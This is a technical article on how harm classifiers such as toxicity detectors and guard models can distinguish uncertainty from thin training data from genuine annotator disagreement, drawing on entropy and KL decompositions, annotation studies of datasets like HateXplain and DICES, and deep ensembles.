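# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in learned harm classifiers

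## Two reasons a harm classifier can be unsure

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that learns from human labels to estimate the probability that a text or an action is harmful. Examples include toxicity detectors that score website comments, guard models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and harmlessness reward models whose scores steer a language model away from harmful replies during training. Any of these can be unsure about a case for two reasons. Its training data may hold too few similar cases, which is epistemic uncertainty, or people may disagree about the case and would still disagree however many were asked, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Several families of statistical methods are designed to estimate the two separately. If they worked, someone looking at a doubtful score could tell whether the classifier lacks examples or whether the case has no clear answer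 under the concept of harm.

Perspective API, a free toxicity detector from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. It has been the standard tool since 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it stays in service until 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) argues that the score does not correspond to severity, prevalence or agreement among annotators. It rejects reading the score as a forecast of how readers would vote, which is what Perspective API's own description sounds like. An archived copy of *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* also reports that Jigsaw normalised the score against a dataset that was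 half toxic and half not, a mixture no real comment section has.

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) traces the same confusion through research on text classifiers in general. Some researchers read a probability of 0.7 as confidence in the model's answer, and they check it by counting how many of the predictions made at 0.7 are right. Others read it as a prediction that 70% of annotators would choose this label for this particular text. These are different properties, because a classifier that gave every comment the overall rate of harmful labels would pass the counting test even though its output would carry no information about how people would vote on any one comment.

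Training does not determine which reading is correct. The classifier turns a text into numbers, weights them, and converts the result into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the weights to give higher probability to the labels people gave. Most datasets record only one label per text, so the classifier can learn about disagreement only from similar texts with different labels. When there are many of these, the output tends to move towards the mix of labels. When the training data contains nothing similar, the output is whatever the weights happen to produce, which can easily be near 0.5.

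### The label distribution, entropy and divergence

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires a target to compare with the classifier's prediction, p. For a given text, with a stated pool of annotators and stated instructions, that target is the label distribution, p*, which gives the share each label would receive if we collected an unlimited number of labels. If 95 of every 100 annotators would call a message harmful, p* is 0.95 for "harmful" and 0.05 for "harmless".

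Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p*) = −Σ p*(y) log₂ p*(y)

where the sum runs over the possible labels y. With two labels it goes from 0 bits, when everybody agrees, to 1 bit, when the vote splits evenly. It climbs quickly in between: a 95-to-5 vote has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and a 70-to-30 vote already has 0.88.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the prediction lies from the label distribution:

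KL(p*||p) = Σ p*(y) log₂ [p*(y) / p(y)]

It is zero when p matches p* exactly and grows as the two part.

Now suppose the classifier pays a penalty for each label that comes in, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it had given that label. (This is also the usual penalty in training.) Its average penalty over unlimited labels is the cross-entropy, −Σ p*(y) log₂ p(y). Adding and subtracting log₂ p*(y) inside that sum gives an identity on which a good deal of what follows depends:

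cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*||p)

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) calls the left-hand side total uncertainty, the entropy term aleatoric uncertainty, and the divergence term epistemic uncertainty. The paper covers question answering, but the same arithmetic applies to harm labels. The entropy term does not contain p, so improving the classifier cannot change it. Better training could, in principle, reduce the divergence to zero.

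"In principle" assumes, as Tomov and colleagues state, that the type of model is flexible enough to represent p*. A classifier that only checks for words on a list of obscenities will never match the label distribution on satire, no matter how much satire its developers train it on. Large neural networks are flexible enough that Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, think we can mostly ignore this source of error, though they add that the shortage of data then matters even more.

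Calling the divergence "uncertainty" is also slightly odd, because it measures how wrong the prediction is, however confident the prediction is. Suppose a classifier mistakes a coded insult for an innocent phrase and gives it a 0.05 probability of harm, when 95% of annotators would label it harmful. The divergence is 3.8 bits, but the entropy of the prediction is only 0.29 bits, so the classifier looks sure. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense is ignorance of the label distribution, which can occur even when the score is confident. Computing it also requires p*, which takes many labels per text to estimate. Deployed methods therefore substitute estimates of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, which may or may not match the quantities they are named after.

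### Two messages with the same score

Picture a moderation queue with two messages in it, both scored 0.5.

One message uses a new coded insult, an ordinary word that a few forums have recently turned into a slur. The training data contain almost no examples of the word used in that sense, but annotators know it, and 95 out of 100 would label the message harmful. The other message is satire, written in the voice of a bigot to mock him. The training data contain many such pieces, and annotators have been evenly split for years on whether to label them harmful.

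| | Coded insult | Satire |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability of harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of annotators who would say "harmful" | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty (cross-entropy) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric uncertainty (entropy of the label distribution) | 0.29 bits | 1 bit |
| Epistemic uncertainty (KL divergence) | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |

The messages have the same total uncertainty because a prediction of 0.5 gives a log loss of exactly 1 bit, whatever the label. They can't be distinguished by score or total, since they differ only in how much of the total is epistemic and how much is aleatoric.

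The messages are invented, but both have counterparts in real moderation. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for retraining Perspective silently, but they name evolving slurs and coded language as a good reason to retrain it. The nearest evidence for the satire comes from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset whose annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on which annotators were divided between "hateful" and "offensive". In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels, the annotators had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted identical words. So they often saw the same evidence but disagreed about whether it made the post hateful or offensive. The posts weren't specifically satire, and overlapping highlights can't rule out every careless label, but inattention alone doesn't easily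 explain the pattern.

More labels would help with the coded insult. Retraining on a few hundred labelled messages that contain the word should move the prediction towards 0.95 and reduce the total uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.29. Spending the same money on labels for the satire would only confirm more precisely that the vote is even, so the total would stay at 1 bit.

A clearer rule can help with the satire. If the instructions say that mockery of bigots counts as harmless even when it repeats their language, annotators who follow them will stop disagreeing. Baan and colleagues note that a dataset built to express one prescribed belief has, by definition, no uncertainty left in its labels, though in practice this presumably holds only as far as annotators apply the rule the same way. This is consistent with aleatoric uncertainty being irreducible, because new instructions create a new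 p*. Without a rule, the sensible options are to send the message to a human moderator, who can weigh the particular case, or to have the classifier abstain.

Mistaking either case for the other wastes effort. If a team treats the insult as a matter of taste, moderators will read the same slur by hand for months, when a modest labelling effort would have resolved it. A team that treats the satire as missing data will use up its labelling budget on a question that labels can't answer.

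Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is useful when a system can postpone a decision or do something to become less uncertain, and most moderation systems can do both. Similarly, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that most current methods for language models estimate total uncertainty and reject the output when it is high, although asking the user for clarification or looking something up would often resolve the doubt. A filter that can only block or pass seems not to need the distinction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument Bayesian statisticians often make, that an agent forced to decide immediately has no use for the source of its uncertainty because the probability already contains everything relevant to the choice.

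Deployed guards that rely only on class probabilities can't distinguish between the two reasons for uncertainty. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety guard for Bangla-language prompts, refuses a prompt when its probability of being unsafe reaches 0.43. Below that, it sends the prompt to review if one minus the highest class probability reaches 0.45, and otherwise lets it through. It treats prompts with the same class probabilities the same way, whatever the source of the uncertainty, so it would refuse both of the messages above, which have a probability of 0.5.

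Qwen3Guard, a guard model for 119 languages and dialects, looks more promising because it has three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement across applications. The satire fits that definition. But such cases were scarce in the training data, so the team used model disagreement to create the label. They split the training set in half, trained a strict and a loose model on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and applied both models to the other half. They labelled a text "controversial" when the strict and loose models disagreed. However, a text near the decision boundary can flip with the training mixture for either reason. The coded insult, which scores 0.5 because the data hardly cover it, could well be labelled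 controversial too, although the annotators agree on it.

### Where the distinction comes from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek word for knowledge. The standard example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin toss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast it with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili will put the odds at fifty-fifty, just as for the coin, but can resolve the uncertainty by looking in a dictionary, which gives "head". But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that a person who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the landing better than chance, so even the coin's uncertainty would then be epistemic.

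Structural reliability engineers faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, defined the distinction relative to the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric if the modeller foresees none. On this view, whether an uncertainty is aleatoric depends on the chosen model.

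Perspective scores a short text without seeing the speaker, the target or the conversation around it. If a new classifier and its annotators could also see that the satire came from a well-known comedy account, many of the split votes might vanish. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature but can separate cleanly once a second is added, although the richer model then needs more data to fit. So uncertainty that was aleatoric for the text-only classifier becomes epistemic for anyone able to supply the context. Some people may still disagree after reading all the context, and that remaining disagreement would point to vagueness, the lack of a sharp boundary in the concept of harm.

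Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, brought both terms into deep learning for images. Their networks labelled each pixel of a street scene or estimated its distance from the camera. They represented epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over the network's weights, which narrows as data accumulate, and aleatoric uncertainty as a spread in the output that the network learns to predict from the image. The aleatoric estimate rose at the edges of objects and for things far away. When the network missed a footpath in one example, only the epistemic estimate rose. Kendall and Gal concluded that modelling aleatoric uncertainty is most useful with large datasets, because the data remove most of the epistemic uncertainty. They also concluded that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data, which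 for a harm classifier include coded insults.

The vocabulary doesn't transfer perfectly to harm, though. A distant lamp post has a definite distance from the camera, even if noise makes it hard to measure, but when a vote on a piece of satire splits evenly, there may be no correct label at all.

Researchers also haven't agreed on one definition of epistemic uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* gives the example of a learner that has narrowed the possible probabilities for an input to just two, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as the disagreement among the remaining candidates, but close to zero if defined as the number of candidates left. Measuring the prediction against p* avoids the dispute, but only where there are enough labels to know p*. The classifier also has to learn its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatory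 and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* illustrates the problem with wind loads on buildings, where engineers fit their model of the wind's randomness to past records, so the model is only as good as the records. There are hardly any records for the coded insult, so neither the classifier's score nor its estimate of how much people disagree about the insult deserves much trust.

A high aleatoric estimate may not mean that the concept of harm is vague for the case at hand, and a high epistemic estimate may not mean that the data are thin. First, the estimates may not track the entropy and the divergence they are meant to measure. Second, even when they do, the uncertainty may have another cause. Annotators disagree because of missing context, clashing values and plain mistakes as well as vague concepts, and a prediction can miss the label distribution because the model is too crude,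 even with plenty of data.

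## What a split vote among annotators can mean

Most harm classifiers learn from the labels of crowd workers, who read each text and pick an answer from a short list. Several people usually label the same text. The makers of the dataset then either keep only the majority answer or publish the share of annotators who gave each answer. These shares are an estimate of the label distribution, p*, and a rough one if only a few people voted.

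### Four datasets and how many people labelled each text

Civil Comments, the largest of the commonly used datasets, contains about two million reader comments from some 50 English-language news sites. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had raters choose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) reports that up to ten people, and sometimes more, rated each comment. The toxicity score is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic. When a comment was a reply, the raters could not see the comment it replied to, according to the documentation in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

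Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) gathered 20,148 posts for *HateXplain* from Twitter and the social network Gab. They searched for words from lists of offensive terms, so the posts are far from a random sample. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the researchers used the majority label. They left out of their analysis the 919 posts that received three different labels. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.46, where 1 means annotators always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. The researchers considered this much higher than in other hate speech datasets.

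The Measuring Hate Speech dataset replaces the single label with a questionnaire. Its 11,143 annotators answered ten questions about social media comments, including whether a comment insults, dehumanises or calls for violence (*Rating the Raters*, 2026). Most of the 50,070 comments have between one and five raters each, according to *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024). The exceptions are 70 reference comments with more than 200 ratings each, which the dataset's makers used to build their scale.

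DICES covers conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from raters in India and the United States. For another 350 conversations, they recruited 123 American raters, balanced by age and ethnicity, who each rated all 350. DICES comes closest to measuring p* directly, but it has only 1,340 conversations. Civil Comments has over a thousand times as many texts, with much less detail about the vote on each.

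### Slips, missing context, different thresholds and vagueness

Annotators may split because some of them misread the text, skimmed it or clicked the wrong button. They may lack context and guess differently about it. They may understand the text equally well but hold different values, or draw the line between harmless and harmful in different places. Or the text may be a borderline case of a vague concept, with no fact that would settle it. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists many more causes for toxicity labels, though most of them fit under one of these.

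Slips are common enough to matter. Aroyo and colleagues discarded the work of 19 of their 123 American raters, some of whom had rushed and some of whom had given every conversation the same label. A classifier described in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) made 597 apparent errors on 1,922 HateXplain test posts. Two researchers reviewed those errors and found a problem with the human label in 335 cases. That isn't a rate of slips, because they reviewed only posts where the classifier and the label disagreed. Some of the problems were also inconsistent boundaries between "offensive" and "hate speech", which could just as well reflect different thresholds.

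Context is easier to study because researchers can supply it. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) showed each of 10,000 Civil Comments posts to five new annotators, along with the post it answered. One post accused someone of "innate bigotry and racism", and 70% of the original annotators had called it toxic. None of the new ones did, since they could see that it answered a complaint that foreigners had ruined their own environment and were coming to do the same here. Context can also make a post seem more toxic. The share of annotators who found "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic rose from 37% to 80% when they saw the post it answered.

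Overall, the score fell for 24.3% of the posts and rose for 9.6%. Those figures overstate the effect of context, because the original scores generally came from about ten people and the new ones from five. If 10% of annotators would call a post toxic, with or without context, a vote of ten and a vote of five would give different fractions 73% of the time by chance alone. The fraction would fall more often than it rose, because a group of ten is more likely to include somebody who objects. When Xenos and colleagues reduced each score to toxic or non-toxic, 94.7% of the posts kept the same label. Large effects of context seem to be rare in ordinary news comments, but the annotators saw only one earlier post and still didn't know who was speaking.

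Differences in threshold show up when one annotator applies a label much more often than the others. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, one annotator marked 34–37% of items as anti-immigrant, while the others marked 16–29%. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a newcomer joined two experienced annotators for the third round and found stigma in 66.7% of the items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two, and agreement dropped to 39%. The newcomer may have been careless, but the TikTok annotator applied the label more often than the others in both the pilot and the main phase, which looks more like a steady threshold.

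Measuring Hate Speech tries to correct for thresholds. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) sets out the statistical model, which estimates how hateful a comment is separately from how demanding each annotator is:

log [P(answer k) / P(answer k−1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is the difficulty of the question, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching answer k rather than the milder answer next to it. The annotator's own term is α (unrelated to Krippendorff's α). If an annotator's α rises by one, the odds of that person choosing the harsher of two neighbouring answers fall by a factor of about 2.7. Each annotator has only one α, so the equation can't represent someone who is strict about insults to one group and relaxed about insults to another, and that person's votes would look like noise.

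Whole pools of annotators also differ. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared raters who identified as LGBTQ, African American raters and a general American group on the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, with five raters from each group per comment. Aroyo and colleagues report that the differences between the groups were statistically significant. In their own 350 conversations, safety experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34%, including 30% that the experts judged unsafe and the crowd judged safe. More crowd labels wouldn't close this gap, because the experts' labels come from a different distribution, p*.

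Vagueness is the hardest cause to isolate. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) describes an attempt to relabel HateXplain posts using the United Nations definition of hate speech and written standards for telling the three labels apart. Krippendorff's α still reached only 0.52, compared with 0.68 for labelling an author's stance and 0.71 for labelling sentiment. The paper attributes this to the fuzzy boundaries of hate speech, which is plausible, but people who share a definition can still apply it differently because their values differ. A better sign of vagueness would be one person labelling the same text inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues note that a rater who sees a borderline comment repeatedly may not answer consistently, partly because the usual rating scales have no option for "slightly toxic".

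Philosophers disagree about whether a borderline case has a correct answer that we can't know. Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that even a vague word has a sharp boundary, but that nobody can locate it. On their view, the satire from the moderation queue is either harmful or not, and half of the annotators are wrong, but no one can find out which half. Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, hold that our use of a vague word allows several acceptable boundaries. "This satire is harmful" is then neither true nor false if it is true on some of those boundaries and false on others. Degree theorists would call it partly true. The label distribution is the same on all three views, since it only records what people would answer. The views differ on whether a classifier that matches p* perfectly is still missing anything. An epistemicist would say that it is, though no training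 data could supply the missing fact.

Collecting more labels in the same way removes none of the four causes. If 5% of annotators misclick, then 5% of an unlimited number of labels will be misclicks, so even slips are part of p* and add to its entropy. Zhang and colleagues instead call disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get more information, such as context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it stays. By that test, disagreement caused by slips or missing context is reducible, while disagreement caused by differences in values is irreducible, as is disagreement caused by vagueness if there is no fact to learn. All of this holds only for a given pool of annotators and a given question.

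### How instructions change the vote

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation instructions. Descriptive instructions invite annotators to give their own opinions, which suits a survey of what people believe. Prescriptive instructions tell them to apply one written rule, which suits a company enforcing a content policy. Many datasets follow neither approach clearly, and Röttger and colleagues argue that the resulting labels are hard to use for either purpose.

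In one experiment, 60 annotators were randomly divided into three groups of 20 to label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and pairs of annotators agreed on 73.9% of the posts on average. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and average agreement was 93.7%. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and average agreement was 72.5%. The detailed guidelines therefore raised agreement, while the short definition alone did not.

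The drop can also be measured in variance. If a vote counts as 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "not hateful", and p is the share of the pool that would say "hateful", the variance of one vote is p(1−p), which is half the chance that two annotators disagree. Its average over the 200 posts was therefore about 0.13 with descriptive instructions and 0.03 with detailed guidelines. The detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the variance, which anyone who took the original question as fixed would have counted as aleatoric and therefore irreducible.

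High agreement only means that annotators applied the rule in the same way. A rule that treated all satire as harmful would also produce high agreement. Röttger and colleagues also accept that no guideline covers every case, and that annotators use their own judgement in the gaps. Published agreement figures therefore reflect the design of the labelling task as well as the difficulty of the texts. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites one hate speech dataset with an agreement score of 0.98 and another with 0.19. The scores use different formulas, but the paper notes that complicated labelling schemes typically produce less agreement than a yes-or-no question.

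### Noise within annotators, disagreement between them, and ignorance of the average

The variance of a rating can be broken down further. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, writes a numerical rating of text x by annotator a as

y = μₐ(x) + ε

where μₐ(x) is the score this annotator would settle on with unlimited care, and ε is a random wobble with variance σₐ². The settled scores have an average over the whole pool, m(x), and a variance around it, τ²(x). If D stands for the data collected so far, the uncertainty about the next rating is

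Var(y | x, D) = σ̄² + E[τ² | D] + Var(m | D)

The first term is the noise in each annotator's own labels, averaged over the pool. The second is the expected disagreement between annotators, and the third is uncertainty about the pool's average.

Suppose half of the annotators would settle on 0.2 for the satire and the other half on 0.8. The average is 0.5, and the disagreement between annotators gives a variance of 0.09. If each annotator's ratings also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, that adds 0.01. If the classifier's developers initially know the average only to within a standard deviation of 0.2, their uncertainty adds another 0.04, for a total of 0.14. A hundred ratings would reduce the 0.04 to about 0.001 and leave the other 0.10 unchanged.

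One rating per person can't separate the first two terms, because each rating arrives with that person's own noise already in it. Yes-or-no votes make this plain. Imagine two pools that both divide evenly over the satire. In one, half of the annotators would always call it harmful and the other half never would. In the other, everyone is torn and answers at random. A single vote from each person comes out even in both pools. But if everyone votes a second time, nobody in the divided pool changes their answer, while half of the torn pool do. In general, if annotator a says "harmful" with probability πₐ, then

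p(1−p) = E[πₐ(1−πₐ)] + Var(πₐ)

and the share of people who change their answer is twice the first term on the right. Halving that share gives the noise within annotators, and the rest of the variance is disagreement between them.

This assumes that people answer afresh. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, and over a long enough gap, people's beliefs about what is toxic change, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The split also doesn't match the four causes exactly. A torn annotator and a careless one both change their answers, so vagueness and slips look alike. Vagueness can also show up as disagreement between annotators, if each of them draws an arbitrary line through the borderline cases and sticks to it.

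Researchers have rarely asked the same people to label the same text for harm twice. In 2021, *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reported no known earlier hate speech work that checked whether annotators agreed with themselves, and in 2023 Zhang and colleagues knew of no study devoted to this kind of variation. Neither could therefore estimate how much of a split vote comes from people who would contradict themselves. Lail considers it unnecessary to separate such self-contradiction from disagreement between people when deciding where to buy more labels, because more labels reduce only uncertainty about the average. That's right for budgeting, but it leaves open whether the annotators behind a split vote hold opposing views or are each undecided.

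### What three votes can't show

Both variances describe the whole pool of annotators, and with three raters per text even the overall split is hard to estimate. If the pool divides evenly over a text, three annotators drawn at random will all say "harmful" one time in eight and all say "harmless" one time in eight, so the text looks unanimous 25% of the time. If 90% of the pool agrees on a text, the chance that three annotators give the same answer is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, so the text looks disputed 27% of the time.

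Imagine a dataset in which people are evenly divided on half the texts and 90% of people agree on each of the others. If three annotators labeled each text, about a quarter of the unanimous votes would be on the evenly divided texts, and about a quarter of the split votes would be on the texts with 90% agreement.

Three votes also give a poor estimate of entropy. With two labels, the entropy of three votes is 0 bits if all three agree and 0.92 bits if one dissents. For the evenly contested text, whose true entropy is 1 bit, the average over many sets of three votes is 0.69 bits. For the text with 90% agreement, the average is 0.25 bits, against a true value of 0.47. Scoring a classifier's aleatoric estimate against the entropy of three votes therefore compares it with a number that is noisy and, on average, too low. Adding raters helps, but slowly. For an evenly contested text, the typical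 error in the estimated share of "harmful" votes is 29 percentage points with three raters, 16 with ten, and 5 with the 104 who remained in DICES after Aroyo and colleagues discarded the careless ones.

Khurana and colleagues trained two versions of RoBERTa-large, a language model, on HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech combined. One version learned from majority labels. The other learned from the votes, softened to allow for the small samples, so three matching votes became 95% rather than 100%, and a two-to-one vote became 73%. Learning from the votes brought the predictions slightly closer to what annotators had said, but the model stayed confident about most of the disputed texts. The researchers note that three to five annotators may be too few for the model to learn the distribution of the crowd's judgments.

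### The disputed posts in HateXplain

The three-rater problem also affects the most detailed study of HateXplain's split votes. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Joshua Muhumuza and two colleagues found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. That rate doesn't necessarily mean that about half of the posts are contentious. If there were only two labels and annotators as a whole favored one of them 80 to 20 on every post, groups of three would still disagree on 48% of posts.

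The pattern of disagreement is more informative than the total. In 405 (42.6%) of 950 disputed test posts, the three annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive", and none chose "normal". Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of the posts with an "offensive" majority, 50.5% of those with a "hate speech" majority and 35.5% of those with a "normal" majority. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that people place the threshold for hate at different points. Their significance test confirms that the three rates differ, but it doesn't test whether 42.6% is more than one would expect for a split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In the other 57.4% of disputed posts, at least one annotator chose "normal" while another chose "hate speech" or "offensive".

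The choice of labels matters here as much as the instructions did for Röttger and colleagues. A classifier that only has to separate harmful from harmless has no use for the line between hateful and offensive. Merging those two labels, as Khurana and colleagues did, would turn all 405 boundary cases into unanimous votes for "harmful" and cut the share of disputed test posts from about 49% to about 28%. (The test set supposedly has 1,892 posts, but the counts for the three labels add up to 1,924. The percentages are nearly the same either way.)

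Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of BERT, a widely used language model. They trained the first on majority labels and the second on vote shares. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and it averaged those outputs to make its prediction.

| | Majority labels | Vote shares | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
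| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on hateful/offensive boundary posts | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on boundary posts | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

All three versions did at least 22 percentage points worse on disputed posts than on unanimous ones. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't fix this and that the solution has to come earlier, for instance by having annotators rate harm on a graduated scale. But the "correct" answer on a disputed post is whichever label two of three annotators happened to choose. If the annotator pool is evenly split between two labels, three new annotators would reverse that answer half the time, and no classifier could expect to score above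 50%. At least part of the gap therefore comes from noise in the labels used for scoring.

The version with one output per annotator was less confident in its errors on boundary posts, which is an improvement, but it made more of them. Averaging the outputs at the end amounts to another vote, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, so it can remove a minority view that one output had learned.

Their evidence against misreading is the overlap between the words that annotators highlighted. For each pair of annotators on a boundary post, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had, and counted 0.3 or more as substantial. Among pairs with different labels, 58.2% were above 0.5. The average was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed about the label and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference well within chance. If disagreement came from inattentive reading, the pairs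 who disagreed should overlap less.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because of how Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights. They asked for highlights only after a majority had called a post hateful or offensive, and they asked for the words that could justify that final label. An annotator who had voted "offensive" may thus have been marking the words that made the post hate speech, in which case the overlap comes from the instructions and doesn't show that the annotators read the post the same way. Mathew and colleagues also couldn't always get the original annotators to do the highlighting, so some highlights may come from people who hadn't voted on the post. Agreement about the words wasn't especially high either. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's α of 0.49 for the highlights and 0.42 for the labels.

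Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three annotators per post they can't distinguish a real difference in threshold from noise, and that a two-to-one split may mean only that one person misread the post.

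## Splitting uncertainty with ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Three votes are weak evidence of how a whole pool of annotators would vote, and a new message in a moderation queue has no votes. The most common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is therefore to compare classifiers' scores instead of people's votes. A team trains several classifiers on the same data, or samples several versions of one classifier, and scores the new message with each. If the training data contain many similar messages, the classifiers should give it similar scores. If the data contain none, training doesn't force the scores to agree, so a wide spread should be a sign that the classifiers saw few similar messages.

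### From several scores to two numbers

Call the classifiers members, and let pₘ be the label probabilities that member m gives the message. The prediction is their average, p̄, and the entropy of that average is the estimated total uncertainty. It divides exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ||p̄)

where M is the number of members. The average entropy of the members is the estimated aleatoric part. The average divergence of the members from their own mean is the estimated epistemic part. Its usual name is mutual information, because it measures how much we would expect to learn about the label by finding out which member to believe.

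This interpretation of the two parts follows from assuming that one member has the label distribution p* exactly right and that each member is equally likely to be that one. The average entropy is then the expected value of H(p*), and the mutual information is the expected value of KL(p*||p̄). The split therefore gives sensible estimates of both when the members are a fair sample of what p* might be, and most of the method's problems arise when they are not.

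Here are two cases with four members each.

| Probabilities of harm from the four members | Total entropy | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

Both averages are 0.5, so a system that uses only the average can't distinguish the two cases. Four scores of 0.5 suggest that the members have all learned the same even split in the labels, as they should for the satire from the moderation queue. In the other case, each member gives a fairly confident score, and half of them must be badly wrong. That suggests that the training data don't determine the answer, as with the coded insult, and that more labels would bring the members' scores closer together.

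Variance offers another version of the split, and *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) sets out both. If pₘ now stands for member m's probability of "harmful", then

p̄(1−p̄) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(1−pₘ) + (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

The total is 0.25 in both cases above. With four scores of 0.5, all of it is aleatoric. With two camps, 0.05 is aleatoric and 0.20 is epistemic, so the epistemic share is 81%, compared with 71% when measured in entropy. The two versions usually agree, but a threshold tuned for one won't carry over to the other.

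This is the same algebra that distinguished annotators who are each unsure from annotators who disagree with each other, now applied to classifiers. Here, though, disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty, whereas disagreement between annotators is part of the aleatoric uncertainty. The method has trouble when the classifiers start to behave like the annotators.

### Where the members come from

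The simplest source of uncertainty estimates is a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks of the same design, five by default, and averaged the predicted probabilities. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and performance got worse.

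When every ensemble member trains on the whole harm dataset, all the members learn from the same annotators' votes. Their disagreement therefore leaves out one source of ignorance, the chance that three other annotators would have voted differently.

An ensemble of five classifiers needs five training runs, five stored sets of weights and five passes over every message. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes deep ensembles as the empirical state of the art for estimating uncertainty in large networks, while noting that they require substantial training and storage.

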